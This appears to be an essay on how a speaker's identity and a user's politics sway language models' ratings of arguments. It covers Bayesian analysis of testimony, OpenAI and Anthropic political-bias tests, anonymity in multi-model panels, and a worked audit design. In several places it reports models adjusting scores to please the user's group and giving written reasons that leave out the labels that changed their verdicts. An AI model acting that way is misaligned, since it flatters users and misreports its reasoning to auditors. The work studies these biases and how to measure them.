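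## When a speaker's group is relevant evidence

A single rating can combine answers to several questions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked down a defence of the debt brake attributed to Saskia Esken. In the same conversation, it gave the text an even lower score, 0.58, when it was attributed to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to her party. The model wrote that this attribution raised questions about whether the position was authentic or representative. Loi points out that doubt about who wrote an argument does not by itself mean the argument is flawed.

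Anyone who assesses an argument attributed to a named source has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the premises are true, and whether that source really made the argument. A speaker's group can be useful evidence about whether the premises are true and who made the argument, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the conclusion follows.

### What a reader can check and what she has to trust

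Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, some directed at the speaker and some at what the speaker says. They illustrate the difference between showing and telling with a woman who has a seashell in her pocket. If she takes it out, you can see that she has it, but if she only mentions it, you believe it because she said so.

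A logical proof, like the visible shell, can convince a listener who doesn't trust the speaker. The philosopher Paul Grice noted that someone who presents a proof expects the premises to convince the listener. This holds only for listeners who can follow the proof. When an audience can't assess an argument, as is often the case with experts' arguments, a speaker can still use it to impress or intimidate them, according to PERITIA's *Watch Dan Sperber on Trust versus Argument*. A language model that can check every line of a proof doesn't need to know who wrote it, though a reader who can't follow the proof may have to rely on the author's record.

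Most arguments about policy contain premises that the reader cannot check. For this reason, Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, defends some *ad hominem* arguments, which answer an argument by pointing to something about the person making it. In one of his examples, a girl accused of stealing her sister's shoes says that she was asleep at the time. Her mother can't check this, but she has never known the girl to lie and knows that the sister often makes things up, so she has good reason to accept the premise. Bondy doubts that facts about a speaker could ever count against the step from premises to conclusion. For example, if the girl was asleep, she did not take the shoes, whether or not she is usually honest.

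Sperber and colleagues say that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that the same person may be both on one occasion but not on another. In their example, you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how models handle other people's advice, cites evidence that people notice such incentives and find research less credible when they learn that private money paid for it. A speaker's political group is weak evidence of their competence on most subjects, but it can be good evidence of what they would like others to believe.

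Many arguments need both kinds of assessment, and Loi recommends splitting them into parts. Suppose someone argues that the debt brake made three towns postpone bridge repairs, that late repairs cost more, and that the rule therefore wastes money. A model can judge whether the conclusion follows without knowing who wrote the argument. If no public record mentions the three towns, the model's confidence in the premise about them may reasonably depend on who reported it.

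### Testimony against interest

The odds calculation for party names on vague statements also works for testimony. Take the claim that the debt brake has held back public investment, and a reader who gives it a 50% chance of being true. By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing the speaker = odds before × (probability that she would say it if true / probability that she would say it if false)

The probabilities in this table are invented.

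| Speaker | Says it if true | Says it if false | Ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her side favours the claim | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Her side opposes the claim | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 75% |

The first speaker would probably make the claim whether or not it is true, so hearing it from her is almost no evidence. The second rarely makes it, but is three times as likely to do so when it is true as when it is false. Claude used similar reasoning to explain why it gave Lindner extra credit when he supported reform.

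Loi thinks that testimony against a speaker's apparent interests deserves extra weight, but only if the speaker really said it, saying it did her real harm of a kind that bears on her reliability, and the reader knows enough about the context to judge that harm.

The evidence is weaker if the speaker may not have made the statement. Suppose that one in five statements attributed to the opposed speaker is invented, and that an inventor would produce this claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. The probability of seeing the claim attributed to her is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34 if it is true, and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if it is false. Belief in the claim rises to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.18), or about 65%, instead of 75%. The same doubt makes little difference when the speaker's side favours the claim, and belief still rises to about 53%.

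A reader is also right to be more suspicious of a statement attributed to an unexpected speaker. In this example, the chance that the statement is invented rises from 20% to 38% for the opposed speaker and falls to 13% for the other one. But a false attribution only removes evidence, which returns the reader to her starting estimate of 50% that the claim is true. It can push her lower only if people who invent statements strongly prefer false claims.

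The condition about cost concerns the ratio. A politician who enjoys provoking her party might make the claim with probability 0.1 whether it is true or false. Her statement would be surprising, but the ratio would be 1, so the reader would learn nothing about whether the claim is true. An apparent concession can also be a sales technique. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who advises persuaders to admit a weakness before presenting their strengths, because audiences may take the admission as a sign of honesty.

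A statement from an unlikely speaker can be weaker evidence if someone went looking for that speaker. Suppose a journalist asks 20 politicians on the opposing side and quotes one who makes the claim. If each politician decides independently with the probabilities in the table, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%, if the claim is true, and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, if it is false. The quotation then raises belief only to 53%, no more than a statement from the claim's usual supporters would. When a model is given only a name above a paragraph, the input doesn't show whether anyone made such a search.

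Under Bayes' rule, a cue's effect can also vary from text to text without any bias. Because the rule multiplies odds, testimony that raises a belief from 50% to 75% raises a belief of 95% only to 98%. *Argument Content and Argument Source* reports two experiments in which people's judgements showed this kind of multiplicative relationship. A model that weighed evidence perfectly would therefore show a cue-by-content interaction when judging whether a claim is true, but not when judging whether a conclusion follows.

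### Ignoring sources or weighing them

Loi contrasts two policies that designers could give an AI system. The policy he calls Platonic has the system ignore the source by default and treat any influence from it as a bias. The policy he calls Liberal, in the constitutional rather than the party-political sense, lets the system consider the source if it makes its own reasons open to challenge and applies the same logic to every side. He accepts the Platonic policy for proofs and other claims that a system can inspect. But he argues that most of what AI systems receive is testimony, and that ignoring the source of testimony discards evidence. In the example above, ignoring the source would leave the reader at 50% when she has grounds for 75%.

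He also argues that nobody can write the right rules in advance. A progressive who defends a conservative position may face a different penalty from a conservative who does the opposite, so giving every unexpected speaker the same extra credit would misjudge at least one of them, and a full list of penalties would never end. Loi draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that humans evolved reasoning mainly to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments. He suggests that if reasoning is a shared activity, a policy should be judged by whether people who want that activity to work could reasonably reject it.

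The argument about lost evidence is convincing, but the one about rules is weaker. Bayes' rule is a general rule, fixed in advance, and it gives different answers when the consequences differ. A Platonic designer could adopt it and leave only the probabilities to judgement. Loi comes close to this by requiring the same logic for progressive and conservative sources, with different inputs for each. The remaining disagreement is about who estimates the probabilities and how anyone else could check those estimates.

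*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for users who press a model to change its answer. A vigilant model should re-examine the question and consider any grounds the user offers, but give no weight to claimed expertise or a reported consensus if it cannot verify them and the user has no record of reliability. In Bayesian terms, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1. That is sensible when anyone can type "I am an economist" and the model can work out the answer itself. It would be too strict when a source with a documented record supplies a premise that the model cannot check.

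### Stereotypes, discretion and dissent

A system's expectations about a group may be prejudiced, in which case its conclusions can be wrong even if it calculates correctly. Bondy discusses a case from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley* that the philosopher Miranda Fricker made well known. Marge sees her missing boyfriend's rings in Ripley's bathroom and concludes that Ripley killed him, but the boyfriend's father dismisses this as female intuition. The father could have applied Bayes' rule correctly and still gone wrong, because he had no grounds for thinking that women misjudge evidence.

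Models may make similar assumptions. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) asked models who would be justified in accepting or rejecting a biased text, and coded their short explanations. In 196 of 300 explanations from five models, the model addressed who would be justified but started from a stereotype and named a group. But a sixth model answered "unknown" in 56 of 60 cases.

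As a safeguard, Loi proposes basing expectations on a source's commitments, track record and public statements, and making that basis visible. This works better for a party with a manifesto than for "a person from China", because a nationality has none. Even an accurate record is not enough for the calculation, since a manifesto shows what a party usually says but not how much more likely its members are to depart from it when the facts require it.

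Exposing a prejudice may also fail to remove its influence. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. In *Naturalizing Logic*, Ransom uses evidence on implicit bias to challenge the view that *ad hominem* reasoning is largely a good habit. A system allowed to weigh sources could therefore do so badly, even when it can state the rules for doing it well.

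Discretion also makes a system harder to audit. Loi accepts that two systems could follow his principles and still weigh the same source differently. If each can produce a reason, an auditor can't easily tell judgement from prejudice. A model's written reasons are poor evidence, since judge models often left out labels that had changed their verdicts. A ban on using names is crude but easy to test, because swapping the name should leave the score unchanged. Loi proposes that systems assess the reasoning, the source and the attribution separately, so that people can challenge each assessment. He concedes that this still has to be turned into a standard for auditors. Separate assessments would at least limit the problem, since auditors could apply the name-swap test to the reasoning score and allow discretion only over the premises and the attribution.

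A system that treats members of a group as likely to agree can also penalize those who don't. A claim can be unusual for its speaker without seeming unlikely to be true. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, studied claims that do seem unlikely. In one model they tested, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Suppose a reader thinks a source has a 50% chance of being reliable and a claim has a 20% chance of being true. If the source makes the claim, her trust in the source should fall to 29%, while her belief in the claim should rise to 43%.

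Collins and colleagues found mixed evidence that people trust a speaker less after hearing them say something surprising. In an experiment with 131 people, surprising claims, such as that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, lowered ratings of the speaker's reliability by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people, the drop was only 0.2 points and could have been chance. In a third experiment, with 416 people, a neutral claim was 0.64 points less convincing if the speaker's earlier claim had been surprising rather than expected. The researchers warn that this habit could feed polarisation, because each side would lose trust in the other's speakers just for saying unexpected things.

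None of this justifies marking down a dissenter. When a member of the FDP criticises the debt brake, her claim is unusual for her party but may be perfectly plausible. The model of reliability gives no reason to trust her less, and the earlier calculation may give a reason to trust her more. A system that confuses unusual claims with implausible ones treats her as if she had said something absurd. It also discards testimony from people who break with their own side, which is often among the most informative available. Rewarding every dissenter would be a mistake too, because it would encourage people to pose as disillusioned members of the other party.

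### When a cue effect is an error

According to Bondy, a response to the speaker can fail because the fact about her is irrelevant to the argument or because the belief about her is unjustified. The calculation adds a third failure, in which a judge gives too much weight to a belief that is both relevant and justified. A cue effect is therefore an error if answering the question doesn't require trusting the source, if the judge lacks evidence for its expectations of that source, or if the judgement moves further than the evidence supports or in the wrong direction.

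What this means in practice depends on the question put to the model.

| Question | What the source's group may legitimately change | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | Nothing | Finding a gap only when an opponent signs the text |
| Is this premise true? | Confidence in what the model cannot check | Doubting a correct sum because of who did it |
| Did this source write the text? | The estimated chance that it did | Treating all members of a nationality as supporters of their government |
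| What does this vague sentence mean? | The interpretation | Using the party's name after an instruction to ignore it |
| Is this policy a good idea? | Beliefs about effects that the text leaves out | Opposing a fully described policy because of its backers |

The last row covers a voter who uses her party's position on a policy as a shortcut. That shortcut is harder to justify once she knows what the policy does.

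Some cue effects are plainly errors by this standard. A note about a "known extremist" lowered one model's scores for mathematics solutions, even though nothing in the working depended on the author's honesty. People make the same kind of mistake. Participants in *Label Over Logic* rated faulty reasoning higher when it carried the human label, although the comments were identical under every label.

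GPT-6 Sol's low score for the national-security argument under CODEPINK's name is harder to classify. A score for an argument's strength can reasonably include confidence in its premises, and Loi says that a gap between sources calls for examination but doesn't prove a fault. But if the model's only reason was doubt that CODEPINK wrote the text, it should have scored the text as if it were unsigned. That experiment didn't test an unsigned version, but the conversation about the debt brake did, and the unsigned text scored 0.65. Claude gave the version attributed to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung 0.58, but should have given it 0.65 too if its only objection was that the foundation might not have written it.

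## Testing and improving the impartiality of model advice

A model can be unfair to the people whose arguments it assesses or to the people it advises, so impartiality has two requirements. The author requirement is that the model's assessment of an argument's merits stays the same when only the named author changes. The user requirement is that the substance of its advice stays the same when only the user's politics change.

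Here, an argument's merits are what a reader can judge without trusting its author, mainly whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A test of the author requirement must therefore have the model judge only the reasoning, not the argument's overall strength.

The user requirement lets a model adapt its answer to the person asking. Suppose a farmer and a city nurse both ask whether a carbon tax would cut emissions. The model can discuss tractor diesel with the farmer and commuting with the nurse, but it should give both the same estimate of the effect, the same main objections and the same degree of confidence. If they ask which of two bills to support, the recommendation may also depend on their goals, such as cheaper fuel or faster cuts in emissions. The model should take those goals from what each user says, not from the user's party. A conservative and a progressive who both care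 most about emissions should get the same recommendation.

To check this, an auditor can ignore the examples and wording in two answers and list the claims, estimates, objections and recommendations in each. The lists should match. A user who asks for the best conservative case against the tax has requested a one-sided answer, and should get the same one whatever her politics.

A model can meet both requirements and still be slanted, for example by scoring every left-wing argument 0.2 too high regardless of who signed it or who asked. In their own tests, developers mainly look for this kind of slant.

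### What developers promise and measure

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which rests on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that it may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new subsection on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of a user's intentions and preferences.

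These two instructions can conflict. A memory that the user votes Republican is evidence about which answer she would like to hear, and the model should not act on it when she asks a factual question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the guidance as adjusting to context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, and political memories are likely to produce such cases. The Spec is a statement of aims, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect it.

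OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. The GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

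The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. In Törnberg and Schimmel's study, the conservative label had the larger effect, but they measured closeness to each party's voters, not one-sidedness.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political (an invented share), up to 1% of political responses could be biased.

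The five questions on a topic also differ in substance. On the American border, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants arriving there, and the mildly conservative one is what the biggest costs of an open border are. Good answers to these would differ, so the test can grade each answer but cannot show whether the substance would change with the user's politics. The test also leaves out web search, where ChatGPT chooses among named sources.

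Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model would score badly if it wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

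| Model | Tested with a system prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

These scores date from November 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since. The test conditions also differed somewhat between models, because the Claude models had a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed. Anthropic says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, and companies that build their own products on Claude do not have to use this one.

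A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by arguing each side equally well without ever mentioning the other. Acknowledging opposing perspectives is therefore a separate behavior, which Claude Opus 4.1 showed in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 judge some of the same pairs, and it agreed with the grader on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But if two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 92% is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that the largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

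Neither company describes a test that shows the model the same argument attributed to different authors. Anthropic's published example contrasts Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, so the party and the policy change together. If a model treated the two requests differently, a tester could not tell whether it had reacted to the party's name or to the policy. A model could score 97% on this test and still react to an author's identity as strongly as the models in Germani and Spitale's experiment did.

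### Hiding the author and what it costs

The most reliable way to stop a name from influencing a score is to leave it out of the prompt. Telling the model to ignore the name is much less effective. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found that models still responded to Austrian party names even when told to ignore them. However, removing the name doesn't always hide which side the author is on.

Hiding the author also removes evidence about premises the model cannot check, who really wrote the text, and what a vague sentence means. It therefore works well for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but poorly for questions of fact or authenticity.

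Running the query twice avoids most of this loss. The model first assesses the unsigned text, then assesses it again in a separate request that names the author. The model or a human reader can then check whether the source justifies any difference between the two answers. Satla and Nagaraj's anonymous condition shows that this comparison can detect a bonus or penalty based on the source, but not that users who receive both answers make better decisions.

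Loi proposes scoring the argument and the source separately, but if a model produces both scores in one answer, its assessment of the source may influence its score for the argument. It would be safer to have the model score the argument without seeing its source, and to use the source only to judge premises that the model cannot check.

Only indirect evidence supports fixed scoring criteria. Jev, the evaluation system in Loi's experiment that scores texts by its own criteria, showed no interaction above his threshold, but neither did GPT-4o. Anthropic's graders used the same written criteria and agreed with one another fairly often, but two graders that both distrust an anti-war group would also agree, so agreement doesn't establish impartiality. Criteria probably help most when they require the grader to identify the sentence or missing step for which it deducts marks, because an auditor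 can then check whether the same flaw loses marks when the argument is attributed to another group.

Fu and colleagues mention two other proposals from Christian and Mazor (2026). In self-blinding, the system hides biasing information from itself before it answers. In counterfactual self-simulation, it works out what it would have said without that information. The second is harder because the model has to predict its own behaviour. If the model merely imagines not knowing the author, the name is still in the prompt, and the Austrian result gives reason to doubt that this works. If it instead sends the question to a fresh session with the biasing information removed, the method is much the same as running the query twice, except that the model may remove too much or too little. For example, deleting "as a conservative" from a question about taxes is harmless, but deleting it from a request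 for conservative arguments changes the task.

Changing a model's general instructions can reduce political slant. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users saw several popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers, which more users trusted. These results concern the political position of answers, not whether authors' names influence a model's judgment. A centrist persona does not solve the problem either, since the personas that Fu and colleagues tested did little to stop models from following the user.

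### Anonymous models in a panel

Some systems have several models score a text and then discuss their scores, so the models' names could also affect their judgments. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, tested whether hiding the models' names from one another reduces conformity. He used TRUST, a system that rates political statements on factual argument, respect for opponents and emotional appeal, each from −2 to +2.

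In each panel, models score statements in three roles: a critical, a balanced and a charitable reader. If the scores differ enough, each reader sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own. Dietrich tested 30 statements on subjects such as the minimum wage, carbon taxes and asylum, running each statement five times per condition. Three panels used a single model in all three roles, and a mixed panel used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

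For each revision, he calculated

movement = (second score − first score) × direction of the peers

where the direction is +1 if the other two models' average was above the first score and −1 if it was below. A model that went from 0 to 1 after seeing higher scores gets +1. The table gives the average movement. Dietrich tested two kinds of anonymity, and ran the condition with visible names afresh for each.

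| Panel | Visible, first run | Hidden in the discussion only | Visible, second run | Hidden everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.230 | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.407 | 0.425 | 0.469 | 0.432 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.644 | 0.641 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| Mixed | 0.354 | 0.351 | 0.391 | 0.422 |

Hiding names in the discussion changed almost nothing. When the name of the model that checks facts before the first round was hidden too, conformity fell by 0.030 to 0.087 in the three single-model panels and rose by 0.031 in the mixed one. Dietrich concludes that names in these two places have opposite effects that cancel out, so an auditor who hides them in only one place could miss a real bias.

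The data are too noisy to support this. None of the differences is statistically significant, as Dietrich acknowledges. The two visible columns come from identical conditions, yet they differ by 0.009 to 0.062, about as much as most of the supposed effects. For Gemini, average movement was slightly higher with names hidden everywhere (0.432) than with names hidden only in the discussion (0.425). Full anonymity seems to help that panel only because the visible condition happened to score higher the second time. Dietrich also never hid the fact-checker's name alone, so he had to infer the effect of hiding it by subtracting one noisy difference from another.

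Even if the reductions are real, they amount to only 8% to 13% of the movement in the single-model panels, so names explain little of it. The rest may be a response to the other models' reasons, which is the purpose of a discussion. Part of it could be chance. An unusually high first score tends to fall on a second attempt even if the model ignores its peers, and since the peers' average is probably lower, the fall can look like movement toward them.

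A different result is more useful in practice. On ten clearly ideological statements, three copies of GPT-5.2 disagreed enough to need a second round in only 10 of 50 runs, compared with 41 of 50 for the mixed panel. Copies of one model are likely to share its political assumptions, and hiding their names cannot add an objection that none of them raises. Dietrich prefers mixed panels partly for this reason. He also says they conform less, but the Claude panel conformed less than the mixed one. The experiment did not vary who wrote the political statements, so it offers no direct evidence about hiding a politician's name from a judge.

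### When users distrust the adviser

Even if a model ignores group cues, its users will still respond to them, and they may have heard that the model itself is on one side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how such beliefs affect a model's influence. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The study covered six misconceptions, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. The researchers instructed the model to argue truthfully for the consensus among academic economists.

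Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message also described the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Others read that the model had biases in no particular direction, and a control group read nothing.

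| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the misconception (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | −1.20 |
| Bias against the participant's party | −0.93 |
| The same, with Altman's possible ties | −0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and full reversals of opinion fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than the message about undirected bias did, so participants reacted to the side the model was said to favour as well as to being told it was imperfect.

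The warned participants kept engaging with the model. Those given the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and the transcripts showed little sign that they had become more dismissive. The model received the same instructions in every group, so the change started with the participants, although the model then had to answer different objections. Even with the stronger warning, 72% of the average change in opinion remained.

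Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings, and the training data cannot lean towards both parties at once, so at least one group was discounting sound economic arguments because of a false or exaggerated cue. A model makes a similar mistake when it marks down a good argument because of its author. Some caution towards an adviser with a known slant is still reasonable, because users cannot check everything it tells them.

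Users' trust is therefore a poor measure of impartiality, because users can come to trust a biased model that agrees with them and stop trusting an unbiased one after a single hostile message. A published audit is better evidence, provided it tests both requirements and outsiders can repeat it.

### An audit with 1,800 calls

A small audit can test both requirements at once. It needs 20 arguments, ten left-wing and ten right-wing, and two sources from opposite sides. Each argument appears under the left-wing source, under the right-wing source and unsigned. The user is left-wing, right-wing or undescribed. With ten repeats of every combination, the number of calls is

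20 arguments × 3 author conditions × 3 user conditions × 10 repeats = 1,800

The calls should run in random order, and each should be a fresh request that asks the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the argument's premises support its conclusion. The question is worded this way because a legitimate doubt about a premise should not count as a failure.

The auditor averages the ten repeats, which leaves nine scores for each argument. She then sorts the scores by whether the author and the user are on the argument's side, and averages them over the 20 arguments. These results are invented.

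| Author | User on the argument's side | User not described | User on the other side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the argument's side | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| On the other side | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The last column tests the author requirement, which is not met. Arguments score 0.08 lower when the author is unexpected, and the unsigned row shows that this is a penalty rather than a bonus for the expected author. The user requirement is not met either, because unsigned arguments score 0.08 higher for a user who shares their politics than for one who does not.

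The interaction between author and user is (0.70 − 0.60) − (0.62 − 0.56) = 0.04, so the author matters slightly more when the user agrees with the argument, as one would expect if the model sides a little with the user's group. In the earlier equation for author, user and text, these results give a = 0.04 for source-position fit, b = 0.03 for sycophancy about the issue and c = 0.01 for siding with the user's group.

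Two more comparisons need the original left and right labels. The first is the average under the left-wing source minus the average under the right-wing source, which shows any general preference for one source. Such a preference cancels out in the table. The second is the author penalty calculated separately for left-wing and right-wing users, which shows whether the model holds the two groups to different standards.

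How sure the auditor can be depends mainly on the arguments. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same prompt, and τ the standard deviation of the true author effect from one argument to another. Each argument has 30 calls under each source, so the average author effect has a standard error of

√[(τ² + 2σ²/30) / 20]

Suppose σ is 0.10 and τ is 0.08. The standard error is then 0.019, which gives a range of about 0.04 to 0.12 around the estimated author penalty of 0.08. An auditor who looked only at the scatter between repeated calls would get a standard error of 0.006 and overstate her precision threefold. That smaller standard error would be accurate for these 20 texts, but users will bring other arguments, and the author effect can differ greatly from one argument to another, as it did for GPT-6 Sol in Loi's experiment.

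More repeats hardly help.

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 arguments, 10 repeats | 1,800 | 0.019 |
| 20 arguments, 100 repeats | 18,000 | 0.018 |
| 40 arguments, 5 repeats | 1,800 | 0.014 |

Doubling the number of arguments and halving the repeats of each keeps the number of model calls the same and improves the estimate more than a tenfold increase in repeats. If the arguments come in opposing pairs on the same topic, the two arguments in a pair may give similar results, so it is safer to treat the topic as the unit of analysis.

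The interaction is harder to measure because it uses only four of the nine combinations. Variation between repeats alone gives it a standard error of 0.014, and any differences between arguments would increase that, so the 0.04 in this example could easily be chance.

The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable. If the limit is 0.03, a model passes only when the whole confidence interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03. If a non-significant effect were enough to pass, the smallest and noisiest audits would be the easiest to pass. With these values, the 20-argument design has an interval of about ±0.04, so it can detect a large bias but cannot show that a model's bias is within the limit. The 40-argument design could show this only if the measured effect were almost exactly zero.

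An audit report should include τ and the score for every argument, because opposite effects can cancel. It should also name the sources. Two organisations cannot represent the whole left and right, so using a different pair for each argument would test the requirement more broadly with the same number of calls.
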